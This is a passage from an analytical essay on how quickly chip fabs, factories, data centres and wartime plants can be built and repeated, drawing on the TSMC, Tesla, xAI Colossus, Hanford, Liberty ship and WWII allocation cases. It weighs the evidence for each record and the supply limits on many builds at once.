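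The wait for equipment also depends on the buyer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, plans its purchases with toolmakers well in advance and expects no bottleneck in its expansion, its finance chief said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC is also converting older machines to make newer chips, which a company without a factory can't do.

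### How long a leading-edge chip factory takes

Chip factories, or fabs, are a hard case because they combine nearly all of these steps. A large one may have a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres and 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, water and chemicals, according to Semiconductor Digest. That is about 100,000 connections. Once the building and its services are finished, engineers check that the temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable, and only then move in the production machines. Most of these machines take hours or days to install and tune, but lithography machines take much longer, according to 3DTested's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*.

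Will Hunt of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, allows a year or more for the building, another year to install and qualify the equipment, and about three months after that. Exyte, a company that builds fabs, has compared regions. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives its figures, which run from the start of permits and design until the fab can begin its first wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips:

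| Region | Months before construction | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |

The physical limits on construction are the same in Arizona as in Taiwan, so at least half of the time it takes to build an American fab comes from other causes. Tom's Hardware blames slow permits and American crews not working around the clock. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* also treats permits as a cause of delay, but notes that they protect communities and the environment.

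A fab still needs a long time to reach volume production after it makes its first wafers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that building a fab takes two to three years and raising its output takes another one to two, with "no shortcuts". He was answering a question about a possible competitor, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but TSMC's own projects outside Taiwan mostly fit his estimate.

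| Fab | Construction began | First machines | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2021 | Late 2022 | Late 2024 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | 2022 | – | End of 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | – | Summer 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) |
| Terafab, Texas | August 2026 | – | Third quarter of 2028 (target) |

Kumamoto was the quickest of the finished fabs. *Taiwan’s TSMC reportedly eyeing Q1 2023 for equipment move-in at Arizona fab* (Taiwan News, April 2022) reported that construction would start in 2022 and production by the end of 2024. TSMC met that date, so it took between 24 and 32 months to go from the start of construction to production. But Kumamoto makes older kinds of chip that don't need EUV machines, so it is only weak evidence of how fast a leading-edge fab can be built.

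At its first Arizona fab, TSMC planned to install machines in September 2022 and reach volume production in early 2024. Labour shortages, the pandemic and trouble with licences delayed construction, and volume production began in late 2024, about two years after the first machines arrived. TSMC expects the second fab to take about one year from machine installation to volume production. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) also gives up to a year for qualifying the lines and increasing output. In October 2026 TSMC was installing the machines and still aiming for volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). If it meets that target, it will have halved the time with a more difficult process, which would suggest that much of the delay at the first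 fab was avoidable.

The buildings also seem to be going up faster. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) reports that TSMC has cut the time to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five, after taking up to three years for the first one in Arizona. In 2025 it was aiming for two years, according to New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years*. The figure of four or five quarters probably covers only part of the work.

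After the machines are installed, engineers still have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A small change early in the process can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. A wafer takes about three months to go through the process, so engineers can fit only about four rounds of trial and correction into a year if each has to wait for the last. Copying a working process avoids many of these rounds. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* describes yields at the first Arizona fab as comparable to those in Taiwan. Wei says that developing the technology for a new generation of chips, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years.

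### What AI engineering could remove

People who doubt that AI could greatly speed up chipmaking point to machines and experiments. A fab can't make leading-edge chips until its lithography machines arrive, however good its engineers are, and engineers must wait months for test wafers before they know whether a change has worked. Simulations can't yet predict how all the steps will interact. Instant analysis of the results would save only days or weeks per round of testing, because the wafers spend most of each round in the fab.

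But better engineers could also need fewer rounds, because they could choose more informative experiments, test several changes at once, and find the cause of a fault from weaker evidence. They could shorten each round too by moving test wafers to the front of the queue, since wafers spend part of the three months waiting for a free machine. During construction, better design and scheduling would prevent some rework and idle time. ASML and its suppliers could use the same help to make more machines.

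Both arguments are sound, and a rough calculation shows when each matters more. A company that already has a process to copy and builds at Taiwanese speed needs 6 months for permits and design, 13 for construction and 12 to reach volume production. Suppose near-perfect engineering cuts these to 2, 10 and 6 months. These reductions are guesses, and the last assumes two rounds of experiments instead of four. If the lithography machines arrive two years after the project starts, installing them takes another three months, so the ramp-up to volume production begins after 27 months.

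| | Ordinary engineering | Near-perfect engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Machines arrive when the building is ready | 31 months | 18 months |
| Machines arrive after two years | 39 months | 33 months |

Near-perfect engineering saves 13 months when there is no queue for tools but only 6 when there is one, because a building finished early has to wait for its equipment. The pessimists therefore have the better case for a newcomer ordering today, though the optimists' case is stronger over five or ten years, which would give toolmakers time to expand. That expansion would still be slower than a single fab's schedule suggests, because ASML's suppliers would also have to build and equip new workshops.

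Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are building in Texas, will test these limits. Musk aims for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but he calls the schedule "very aggressive" and puts "big error bars" on it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). Work began on 6 August 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *Elon Musk empieza a construir la fábrica de chips más grande*, which leaves 23 to 26 months. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites construction data with an October start date, which would make the schedule look about two months shorter. By Exyte's figures, an ordinary American fab would only be starting its first wafers after 24 months of construction.

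The target leaves 27 to 30 months from March 2026, when Musk presented the project. That is less than the 33 in the table, so Terafab probably needs its lithography machines sooner than a new customer would normally get them. ASML's finance chief has said that its expansion plans allow for Terafab's needs. Musk's companies could also save time by using another company's process. Intel is likely to remain a partner, and TSMC has confirmed that it is discussing the project and might sublease part of the site, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. The arrival of the first EUV machine will be a better guide to the schedule than the speed of building construction.

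## Testing whether a record can be repeated

A company that set a record through skill should be able to come close to it again, while one that was mostly lucky will usually be slower the next time. Tesla and xAI have both built again since setting their records, so their later build times can be compared with those records. Wartime American shipyards offer a much larger test, because they built thousands of ships to the same design.

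### Tesla's second Shanghai factory

In 2024 Tesla began building a second factory in Lin-gang, the Shanghai zone where it had built its car plant in 2019. The new factory makes Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers that store electricity for power grids.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Tesla announces the factory |
| December 2023 | Lin-gang starts using a new approval package for it |
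| 13 May 2024 | Construction permit |
| 23 May 2024 | Groundbreaking |
| December 2024 | Buildings complete |
| 11 February 2025 | Production begins |

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* (2025) reports that the first Megapack was made nine months after Tesla acquired the land, three months less than the 12 it gives for the car factory. The comparison is fair if both periods start when Tesla got the land, because it got the car factory's plot in October 2018 and made its first complete trial cars there a year later. Measured from groundbreaking, the battery factory took 8.7 months and the car factory took 9.5, so only about one of the three months saved came from faster building. The other two came from starting work sooner, since Tesla waited nearly three months to break ground after getting the land in 2018 and a few weeks at most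 in 2024.

The approval package probably explains much of that. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024), officials set out all the requirements before the formal approvals started, arranged them around the project's milestones, and spared the company from dealing with each department separately. Firms can use this service while their investment plans are still uncertain, and Tesla had it for five months before the permit came. According to one of its directors, the zone's administration also drew up the whole construction plan for Tesla and checked each step, starting with the land. Few governments do that for a private factory, so this project had, if anything, more government help than the one that set the first record.

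Tesla's second Shanghai factory, which makes Megapacks, was slower than its first if the count starts at the announcement instead of groundbreaking. Chen's *Tesla's Shanghai Megapack factory goes from groundbreaking to production in 9 months* dates the announcement to April 2023, about 22 months before production began. The first factory, which makes cars, took about 15 months from its agreement with the city to its first trial cars.

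The 13 months between the announcement and groundbreaking may have been Tesla's choice. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla energy storage plant breaks ground* reports that Tesla and Lin-gang took only one month to agree on the project. Chen reports that Tesla signed a BYD subsidiary as its second battery-cell supplier in March 2024, with deliveries to start in early 2025. A company has little reason to finish a factory long before its parts arrive. If Tesla waited for that reason, the 22 months are weak evidence of how fast it could have opened the plant, though they do show that a company able to build quickly may choose not to.

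The battery factory was also an easier job. It cost about $200 million, roughly a tenth of the budget for the car factory's first stage. It is planned to make 10,000 Megapacks a year, or about 200 a week, compared with 5,000 cars a week at the car factory. Tesla buys the cells from BYD and from CATL, its main supplier, so the factory mostly assembles finished parts. Even a builder that had not become any faster might have been expected to save more than a month on such a plant.

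Tesla built quickly twice in the same place, so luck is not a good explanation for the first fast build. Its speed looks less unusual beside that of other Chinese factories, which Denain and Rivière say usually take 10 to 12 months to build.

### Colossus 2

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis on 7 March 2025 for its second data centre, Colossus 2. By 22 August Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers at the site, enough to cool about 200 MW of equipment. They wrote that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15.

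Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported the site's chillers as 200 MW "up and running", and said more than a gigawatt (1,000 MW) was possible within the quarter. But chillers don't show that any computers are working. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a dated log based mainly on satellite images and company filings, notes that the gas turbines meant to power the site were not yet fully connected in early September. It dates the first working cluster to October.

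The log records IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers, and gives computing capacity as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Date | Months from purchase | IT power | Capacity in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 7.4 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | 13.0 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | 15.3 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | 23.7 | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

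Whether xAI matched its own record depends on whether you count chips or computing capacity. xAI says it put 100,000 chips online at the first Colossus in four months, although they may not all have been running by then. The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 took more than seven months, but they were newer and much more powerful. Colossus 2 passed the computing capacity of 200,000 H100s in under eight months, while the first Colossus took nine months to reach that level.

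The comparison with Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI overstates xAI's speed, because xAI again started with an existing building. A fast builder would need perhaps five to eight months to put up a shell like the first Colossus's. Adding that to the 5.5 months xAI took to install its cooling gives 10.5 to 13.5 months, compared with 15 for Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. The warehouse may therefore account for most, but probably not all, of xAI's lead at this stage.

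xAI again supplied power with rented gas turbines and no permit, this time in Mississippi. When opponents asked a court to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview. So xAI has shown that it can repeat its speed when it finds an empty building, turbines to rent and a lenient regulator. It found all three twice within about a year, which is some evidence that finding them was not just luck.

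### How long rival campuses took to reach a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that large American data centres take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW from the start of construction. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The 1 GW refers to facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads and is usually 20 to 50% higher than IT power.

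AIgazine's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus II Reaches 1 GW in Just One Year* gives times for individual campuses, apparently read from Epoch AI's chart. It isn't a strong source, because it reports xAI's projection as already achieved and gives 8.7 years for Meta's Prometheus campus, which is far outside Epoch AI's range. Its other figures fit that range.

The last column below shows Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power plus 20 to 50%, as a check on the forecasts. Where only an earlier computing capacity is known, power is assumed to have risen in proportion to computing capacity.

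| Campus | Forecast time from start | Forecast date for 1 GW | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle | Nearly 2 years | January 2026 | Between 9 February and 23 March 2026 |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | 1 year | February 2026 | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026 |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | About 3 years | March 2026 (borderline) | Still below 1 GW |
| Meta, Prometheus | – | May 2026 | Probably still below 1 GW |
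| Oracle and OpenAI, Abilene | 2.1 years | July 2026 | After 23 May 2026, now about 1 GW |

Most of these campuses were late even against forecasts made a few months ahead. Colossus 2 took 13 to 15 months instead of 12, which was still about nine months faster than New Carlisle. But New Carlisle seems to have reached a gigawatt first. Elon Musk had announced the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" on 17 January 2026, when Epoch AI's log listed Colossus 2 at 239 MW of IT power. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a report reposted under that title by 3DTested, put the site's cooling at 350 MW at about that time.

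All these dates are estimates. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or from local permits. It normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior and install the racks. It sets a later date if no cooling or power equipment is visible by then. It works out capacity mostly from the number and size of the cooling units, and checks the result against permits and company statements.

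Each step can introduce an error. A builder that fits out a hall in 100 days will appear to have taken 50 days longer, unless another document gives the true date. Sharp images are sporadic, so a threshold crossed between two of them could have been crossed on any day in the gap, which is ten weeks for Colossus 2. The cooling model's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans run, though they were within a factor of 1.5 where Epoch AI had something to compare them with.

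If the June estimate for Colossus 2 were 1.5 times too high, the site would have had only about 820 MW of facility power and would not yet have reached a gigawatt. An error that large is unlikely, because a separate calculation from the turbines gave about 900 MW of IT power and the company's filing described an expansion of similar size. Estimation errors could still explain a difference of two or three months between campuses, but not the difference between one year and three.

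Construction times are also counted from different starting points. The count for Colossus 2 begins with land clearing beside an existing warehouse, while others begin with an empty field. Epoch AI reports in its overview of *AI data centers* that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is a more suitable baseline for projects without an existing building.

### Hanford's second and third reactors

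At Hanford, DuPont built two more reactors, D and F, to essentially the same design as B Reactor. B was complete in mid-August 1944, D apparently in late November 1944, and F in early February 1945. OSTI gives the dates for D and F the other way round, but Hanford Site's *D and DR Reactors* says that D was the world's second full-scale reactor and started operating in December 1944. The Department of Energy's *Front face of F Reactor, Hanford, February 1945* is also consistent with F being last.

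D Reactor followed B by about 15 weeks, and F followed D by about ten. B Reactor was therefore not a fluke, since DuPont finished two more large reactors within six months of it. The intervals do not show how long each reactor took, because crews worked on several at once. A company that opens a plant every ten weeks may still need more than a year for each. DuPont also reused the same design, site organisation and claim on scarce materials, all of which another builder would have had to put in place first.

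### The Liberty ships

Two or three repeats are too few to show how building times change with practice. Eighteen American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, simple cargo ships of one standard design, between 1941 and 1945. The early ones took about 230 days each by one account and 355 by another, but by 1943 the typical ship took about 40 days.

Economists often describe such a fall with a learning curve:

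T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b),

where T(n) is the time taken by the nth ship and b measures how quickly the time falls. Every doubling of the number built multiplies the time by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the time by 20%. Starting from 230 days, the second ship would take 184 days, the fourth 147 and the eighth 118. After eight doublings, the 256th ship would take 39 days, very close to what the yards were achieving in 1943.

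As the number of ships rose, the yards also gained equipment, changed their methods and took on more workers. A curve based only on the number of ships, however well it fits, includes the effects of these changes in the apparent effect of practice. The hours of labour in each ship fell from about 1.4 million to under 500,000, a factor of about three, while the days taken to build each ship fell by a factor of between five and nine. The yards must therefore have been putting two or three times as much labour into each ship per day, which depends partly on space and staffing.

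Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives data on the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. Estimates of the learning rate changed noticeably once he included investment, and part of the measured gain in output per worker had come at the expense of quality. His draft, Thompson (1997), attributed virtually all of the gain at Calship, one of the largest yards, to more capital per worker, lower quality, new production methods and fuller use of the yard. The published abstract doesn't go that far, so it is safer to conclude only that practice explains less of the gain than the simple learning curve suggests.

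Someone planning a new factory needs to know why the yards became faster. If the speed came from buying more equipment, a rich newcomer could buy the same equipment at the start. If it came from practice, the newcomer would have to complete several slow builds first. If it came from lowering standards, some of the gain wasn't real.

Thompson measured quality by how likely a ship was to develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. American wartime ships suffered nearly 1,500 significant fractures, and three Liberty ships broke in half without warning. Many people blamed hurried work by inexperienced welders. The metallurgist Constance Tipper showed that the steel became brittle in cold water and that cracks could run through a welded hull. The yards had chosen welding over riveting largely to save time and labour. Both explanations can be true, because a crack can start at a badly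 finished joint and spread through brittle steel.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that shipyards slowed much less after stopping for a while or losing their workers than earlier studies had reported, and possibly not at all. That is encouraging for companies that build a large factory only every few years.

Such companies still learn slowly because they take years to double the number of plants they have built. If each doubling cuts building time by 20%, a firm that opens one plant every two years would need 14 years to get from its first plant to its eighth, which would take roughly half as long to build. A shipyard finishing several ships a month could make the same improvement in its first year.

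### The fastest ship and the average ship

The *Robert E. Peary* is the best-remembered Liberty ship. A yard in Richmond, California, laid its keel just after midnight on 8 November 1942, launched the ship four days and 15 hours later, and delivered it seven and a half days after laying the keel. The previous record, set in Oregon that September, was ten days.

At the time, the Richmond yard needed about 50 days to build an ordinary ship. For the record attempt, it built as much of the ship as it could in advance, in sections of up to 250 tons with the engines already in place, and laid the sections out in the order the workers would need them. The record time does not include this preparation. The yard did not repeat the record, and the shipyards could not have built every ship this way because they lacked the steel and capacity.

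The average building time settled at about 40 days in 1943. A prediction based on the *Peary*, which took about seven days, would have been too low by a factor of about five, while one based on the Richmond yard's ordinary 50 days would have been only a quarter too high. The record did show what a yard could do with one ship if it prepared everything in advance, and the wider use of prefabrication helped bring down the average.

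### Using later builds to judge a record

The best estimate of how fast a record-setting builder will finish its next project is the average construction time of the projects it built after the record. That average should exclude the record, because people chose it for being fast. If luck typically makes a project take about a third longer or a quarter less time, one later project is weak evidence, but averaging four cuts the uncertainty from luck roughly in half.

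A short calculation shows how much of the record builder's advantage lasted. If an ordinary project takes m, the record took T₁ and later builds averaged T₂, the share of the advantage that remained is

k = ln(T₂ / m) / ln(T₁ / m).

Because the formula uses logarithms, a cut from 24 months to 12 counts the same as a cut from 12 to 6. k is 1 if the builder matched its record and 0 if it went back to the ordinary time. For the *Peary*, m is 50 days, T₁ is 7.6 and T₂ is about 40, so k is about 0.12. Even this overstates how well the record was repeated, because yards everywhere were getting faster. The formula is useless when the record was only slightly better than the ordinary time, as with Tesla in Shanghai, because small differences in the times then change k greatly.

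The later builds also have to be comparable. A smaller or simpler plant makes the builder look faster than it is, as the Megapack factory does for Tesla, while a plant the owner had no reason to rush makes the builder look slower. Anyone comparing the builds also needs to check separately whether the builder again had each condition behind the record: an existing building, the same help from the government, the same priority for materials and the same design to copy.

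A repeat under those same conditions, as with Colossus 2, shows that the builder can use them well, but not that it could build as fast without them. A repeat under different conditions is more useful to most people making an estimate. Tesla took 21.5 months from the start of construction to first deliveries at Grünheide, compared with 12 in Shanghai. The Grünheide figure is a better starting point for estimating another car factory in Germany, even though a second Shanghai factory supports the shorter figure.

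## Testing whether many record builds can run at once

A record build can slow other projects. If it hires the spare equipment, employs most of the local specialists and goes to the front of its suppliers' queues, another project starting the same month will take longer. Forecasts of rapid industrial growth usually require hundreds of new plants, so they depend on how many can be built at the same time.

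Each scarce input sets its own limit. If one build needs an amount a of the input, and all builders together can get hold of S during the period, the number of builds that can run at once is at most

N = S / a.

The input with the lowest N limits the whole programme. S is the existing stock plus whatever suppliers add in the meantime. The first few builders can draw on the existing stock, but later ones have to wait for new production.

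### The supply of mobile cooling

xAI reportedly rented a quarter of America's mobile cooling capacity for Colossus. The figure comes from the company itself. Buntz reported it after xAI's launch event for its Grok 3 model, and Musk repeated it in a later talk, according to a summary of *Digital Superintelligence, Multiplanetary Life, and How to Be Useful*. Neither account gives the number of machines or explains how xAI knew the national total, so the claim remains unverified.

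The heat from Colossus gives a rough check. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the computers used 35 MW on 11 August 2024 and 139 MW on 2 September. Nearly all of that becomes heat. An air-cooled chiller that Trane (2026) rents out removes up to 2 MW, so 139 MW would need about 70 of them. If those 70 were a quarter of the country's total, the country had about 280, with a capacity of 556 MW.

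That seems low for a country where hospitals, factories and offices hire chillers when their own break down. xAI may have meant only the largest units, or only those free that summer. The September estimate also appears to rely on Musk's claim that all 100,000 chips were online. If Colossus had only 43 MW of power by then, as the low end of the earlier estimate implies, the national total would be 172 MW, which is even harder to believe.

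If the claim is true, at most four builds like Colossus could have run at once until manufacturers made more machines. The actual limit would have been lower because other customers were already using some of the fleet. If half of it was on hire elsewhere, for example, only two builds could have run at once.

The shortage probably lasted only months. The chillers that SemiAnalysis counted at Colossus 2 in August 2025 had over 40% more capacity than Colossus needed, although xAI may have bought them rather than rented them. Rented chillers can move to another site after a build. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI, xAI had disconnected or removed all the air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 and was using cooling towers. If each build kept its share of the fleet for a year, four builds could start every year without new chillers.

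Mobile gas turbines may stay scarce for longer because xAI has held on to them, with 69 at Southaven. In a letter to Musk, Congressman Pallone (2026) quotes a reference to the "world's largest mobile gas turbine fleets" as a sign that the company intends to expand its use of them. A rival trying to copy Colossus would have to find turbines elsewhere.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

The United States tried to build nearly everything at once in 1942. In January President Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 the next, along with tanks, ships and guns on a similar scale. The armed services then added up what their forces needed and ordered it.

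Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, two economists at the War Production Board, checked whether the total was possible. Nathan chaired the board's Planning Committee, and Kuznets headed the committee's Program Analysis and Research Section, according to minutes the board published. Kuznets had helped develop national income accounting, which measures what an economy produces in a year. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes how the two men used estimates of national output and the labour force to challenge the military's demands. Each programme might be feasible by itself, but together they required more goods and workers than the country would have.

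In September the economists sent a report to the main planners. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, was furious, and the two sides argued for two weeks, according to HistoryNet. The military eventually conceded that its objectives "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production". In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the programme for 1943 by 14%, from about $93 billion to about $80 billion. American factories made roughly 86,000 aircraft in 1943, far more than ever before but well below the 125,000 Roosevelt had asked for.

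A target that is too high can reduce output. If there is enough steel each year for 100 plants and the government starts 150, sharing the steel equally means that none is finished after a year and all 150 open after 18 months. Supplying 100 plants first would open those six months earlier without delaying the other 50. There was still a reasonable case for high targets, since they might draw out an effort that no statistician could foresee.

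Shortages of parts make the problem worse. HistoryNet's examples of unbalanced production include aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches. Suppose every project needs k different scarce parts, and there is enough of each part for a share q of the projects. If the parts go to projects independently of one another, the share that gets everything is

q^k.

If five parts were scarce, with enough of each for 80% of the projects, allocating each part independently would allow only 33% of the projects to be finished. Planners could raise this to 80% by giving all five parts to the same projects.

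### From priority ratings to allocations

Priority ratings did not solve this problem, because a rating sets an order's place in the queue but doesn't limit the queue's length. Every agency had good reason to want the top rating for its own work. By mid-1942 so many orders had reached the highest grade, A-1-a, that the government added the AA grades above it. The AA grades filled up too, as the Manhattan Project found at General Electric.

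During the summer and autumn of 1942, dozens and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because materials ran out. The Manhattan Project could still get its parts by using AAA ratings, but only because most other programmes could not use them. If every programme had received AAA ratings, they would have given no more priority than AA-1 ratings did.

The government's first attempt to share out materials, the Production Requirements Plan, had each manufacturer apply separately for what it needed. Time magazine called this a "horizontal every-producer-for-himself setup" and reported that it had failed because of its own red tape. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the War Production Board, produced a replacement within six weeks.

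His Controlled Materials Plan covered steel, copper and aluminium. The board estimated how much of each metal would be available in the next quarter and divided it among 14 "claimant agencies", such as the War Department, the Navy and Lend-Lease (which supplied the Allies). Each agency had to fit its programmes within its share, which it allotted to its main contractors, who passed part of their allotments to their suppliers. An agency that wanted more metal for tanks had to take it from its other programmes, so it no longer gained by exaggerating the importance of every order.

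The plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Manufacturers still used ratings to schedule components. Much of the early rise in war production happened in 1942, so the plan can't explain that rise. But it did guarantee that the government would not promise the same ton of steel to two programmes.

Sharing out metals could not resolve competition for finished components. Early in 1943 the Navy's escort ships, the Army's high-octane aviation fuel and the synthetic rubber programme all needed the same kinds of components, and there were not enough for all three. Each was urgent because escorts protected convoys from submarines, aircraft needed the fuel, and Japan had captured most of the country's sources of natural rubber. William Jeffers, who ran the rubber programme, finally had to accept 43.6% of what he wanted, according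 to Time's *Struggle for Power*.

A rubber plant that got its parts could still go up quickly, so its building time would be a poor guide to building times at plants that had to wait. The same is true of the Oak Ridge works, which took nearly all the output of some suppliers. Using a wartime record to estimate how fast a whole industry could expand therefore also requires looking at the industry's total output.

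### How fast wartime output grew

Denain and Rivière compared the growth of several industries before and after a sudden rise in demand. A multiplier of 2 means annual output doubled in a year. The last column shows the later rate as a doubling time.

| Industry | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
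| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

In the cases considered most comparable to robots, the shock raised the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber grew faster, but it started from almost nothing and still took four years to become a full industry. These figures show that a country can expand production very quickly without every plant setting a record. Tank and aircraft production also drew on a large stock of car factories, which owners converted instead of building new plants from nothing.

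Government money could not expand every industry at the same rate. The next table uses Federal Reserve indexes (1939 output = 100) reproduced in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*.

| Industry | 1941 | 1943 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipbuilding | 375 | 1,815 | 4.8 times |
| Aluminium | 189 | 561 | 3.0 times |
| Aircraft | 630 | 1,842 | 2.9 times |
| Steel | 171 | 202 | 1.2 times |

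Shipyards increased their output almost fivefold while steel output rose by less than a fifth. They could do this because they used steel that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, above all into civilian goods such as cars. The government stopped car production for private buyers in February 1942, and after that no more steel could be freed by cutting it. One industry can grow very fast by taking inputs from others, but all of them together cannot grow faster than the inputs they share.

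The economic historian Alexander Field argues that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war. Factories switched suddenly to unfamiliar products and stood idle when materials ran short, which led firms to hoard supplies. Some products, such as the Liberty ships, did take far fewer hours to build as workers gained practice, but Field attributes the overall rise in output to more workers, machines and hours rather than more efficient use of them. A private economy probably could not match the wartime growth rates without similar waste.

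### Equipment and workers for data centres

Data-centre builders in 2025 and 2026 have competed in much the same way, with money in place of ratings. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article for SemiAnalysis, report the following waits:

| Item | Wait |
|---|---|
| Most critical electrical and cooling equipment | More than a year |
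| Main product lines at GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | 3–4 years |
| Bushings for one maker's transformer tap changers | 3–5 years |
| Connection to the grid in several large cities | 7–10 years |

GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Electric both supply equipment for power plants, and the wait for new gas turbines can be several years. Large builders now also order switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits, well before construction. Manufacturers can't deliver a transformer without two small parts: the tap changer, which adjusts its voltage, and the bushings, which are insulated fittings that carry current through a barrier.

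Buyers now commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue for on-site power equipment. A rich company can shorten its wait this way, but until the manufacturer makes more equipment, another buyer has to wait longer. Cancellations free little capacity because the next customer takes the place.

The gas turbine makers' plans give a rough idea of the total. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, 2025), the three largest expect to sell about 100 GW of generating capacity over five years, or 20 GW a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. Powering all of it with gas turbines would take 52 GW of new capacity a year, more than two and a half times what the three companies expect to sell to all customers.

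Workers could also run short. Patel and Dean note that the 1.2 GW data centre in Abilene, Texas, has a workforce of more than 5,000. At that rate, building 100 GW at the same time would take about 417,000 people, only 5% of the some 8 million construction workers in the United States. Electricians are a tighter limit, since the country has just 800,000. Assuming they made up 40% of the workforce on each site, the projects would need 167,000 of them, about a fifth of the country's supply.

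Spreading the work out would require fewer workers at once. If builders completed the 100 GW evenly over five years and each site took two years, about 40 GW would be under construction at any time. That would take 167,000 workers, including 67,000 electricians.

Building each site in one year instead of two would not reduce that number, because half as many sites would be under construction at once but each would need twice as many workers. In practice the number of workers would rise, because rushed crews spend more time waiting and work more hours while tired. Record speed therefore doesn't help a country that is short of electricians, even if it is useful to the owner of one site.

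### Whether half of the new data centres are late

On 1 April 2026 Bloomberg published an article on American data centres' dependence on Chinese electrical parts. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the article used figures from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW of new capacity in the United States in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. Other news outlets turned this into a claim that half of the data centres due that year faced delay or cancellation.

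Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline's list is mostly publicly announced projects, many of which never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. They add that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that developers build to rent out.

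Part of the dispute is about what to count as a delay. A large data centre on which construction had not started by April was very unlikely to open by December, and neither side suggests otherwise. Sightline's figures make such a project look late, while SemiAnalysis had never expected it in 2026. They disagree more substantially over how much is under construction, and outsiders can't settle this because SemiAnalysis doesn't publish its full data. SemiAnalysis also sells a forecast that competes with the one it criticises.

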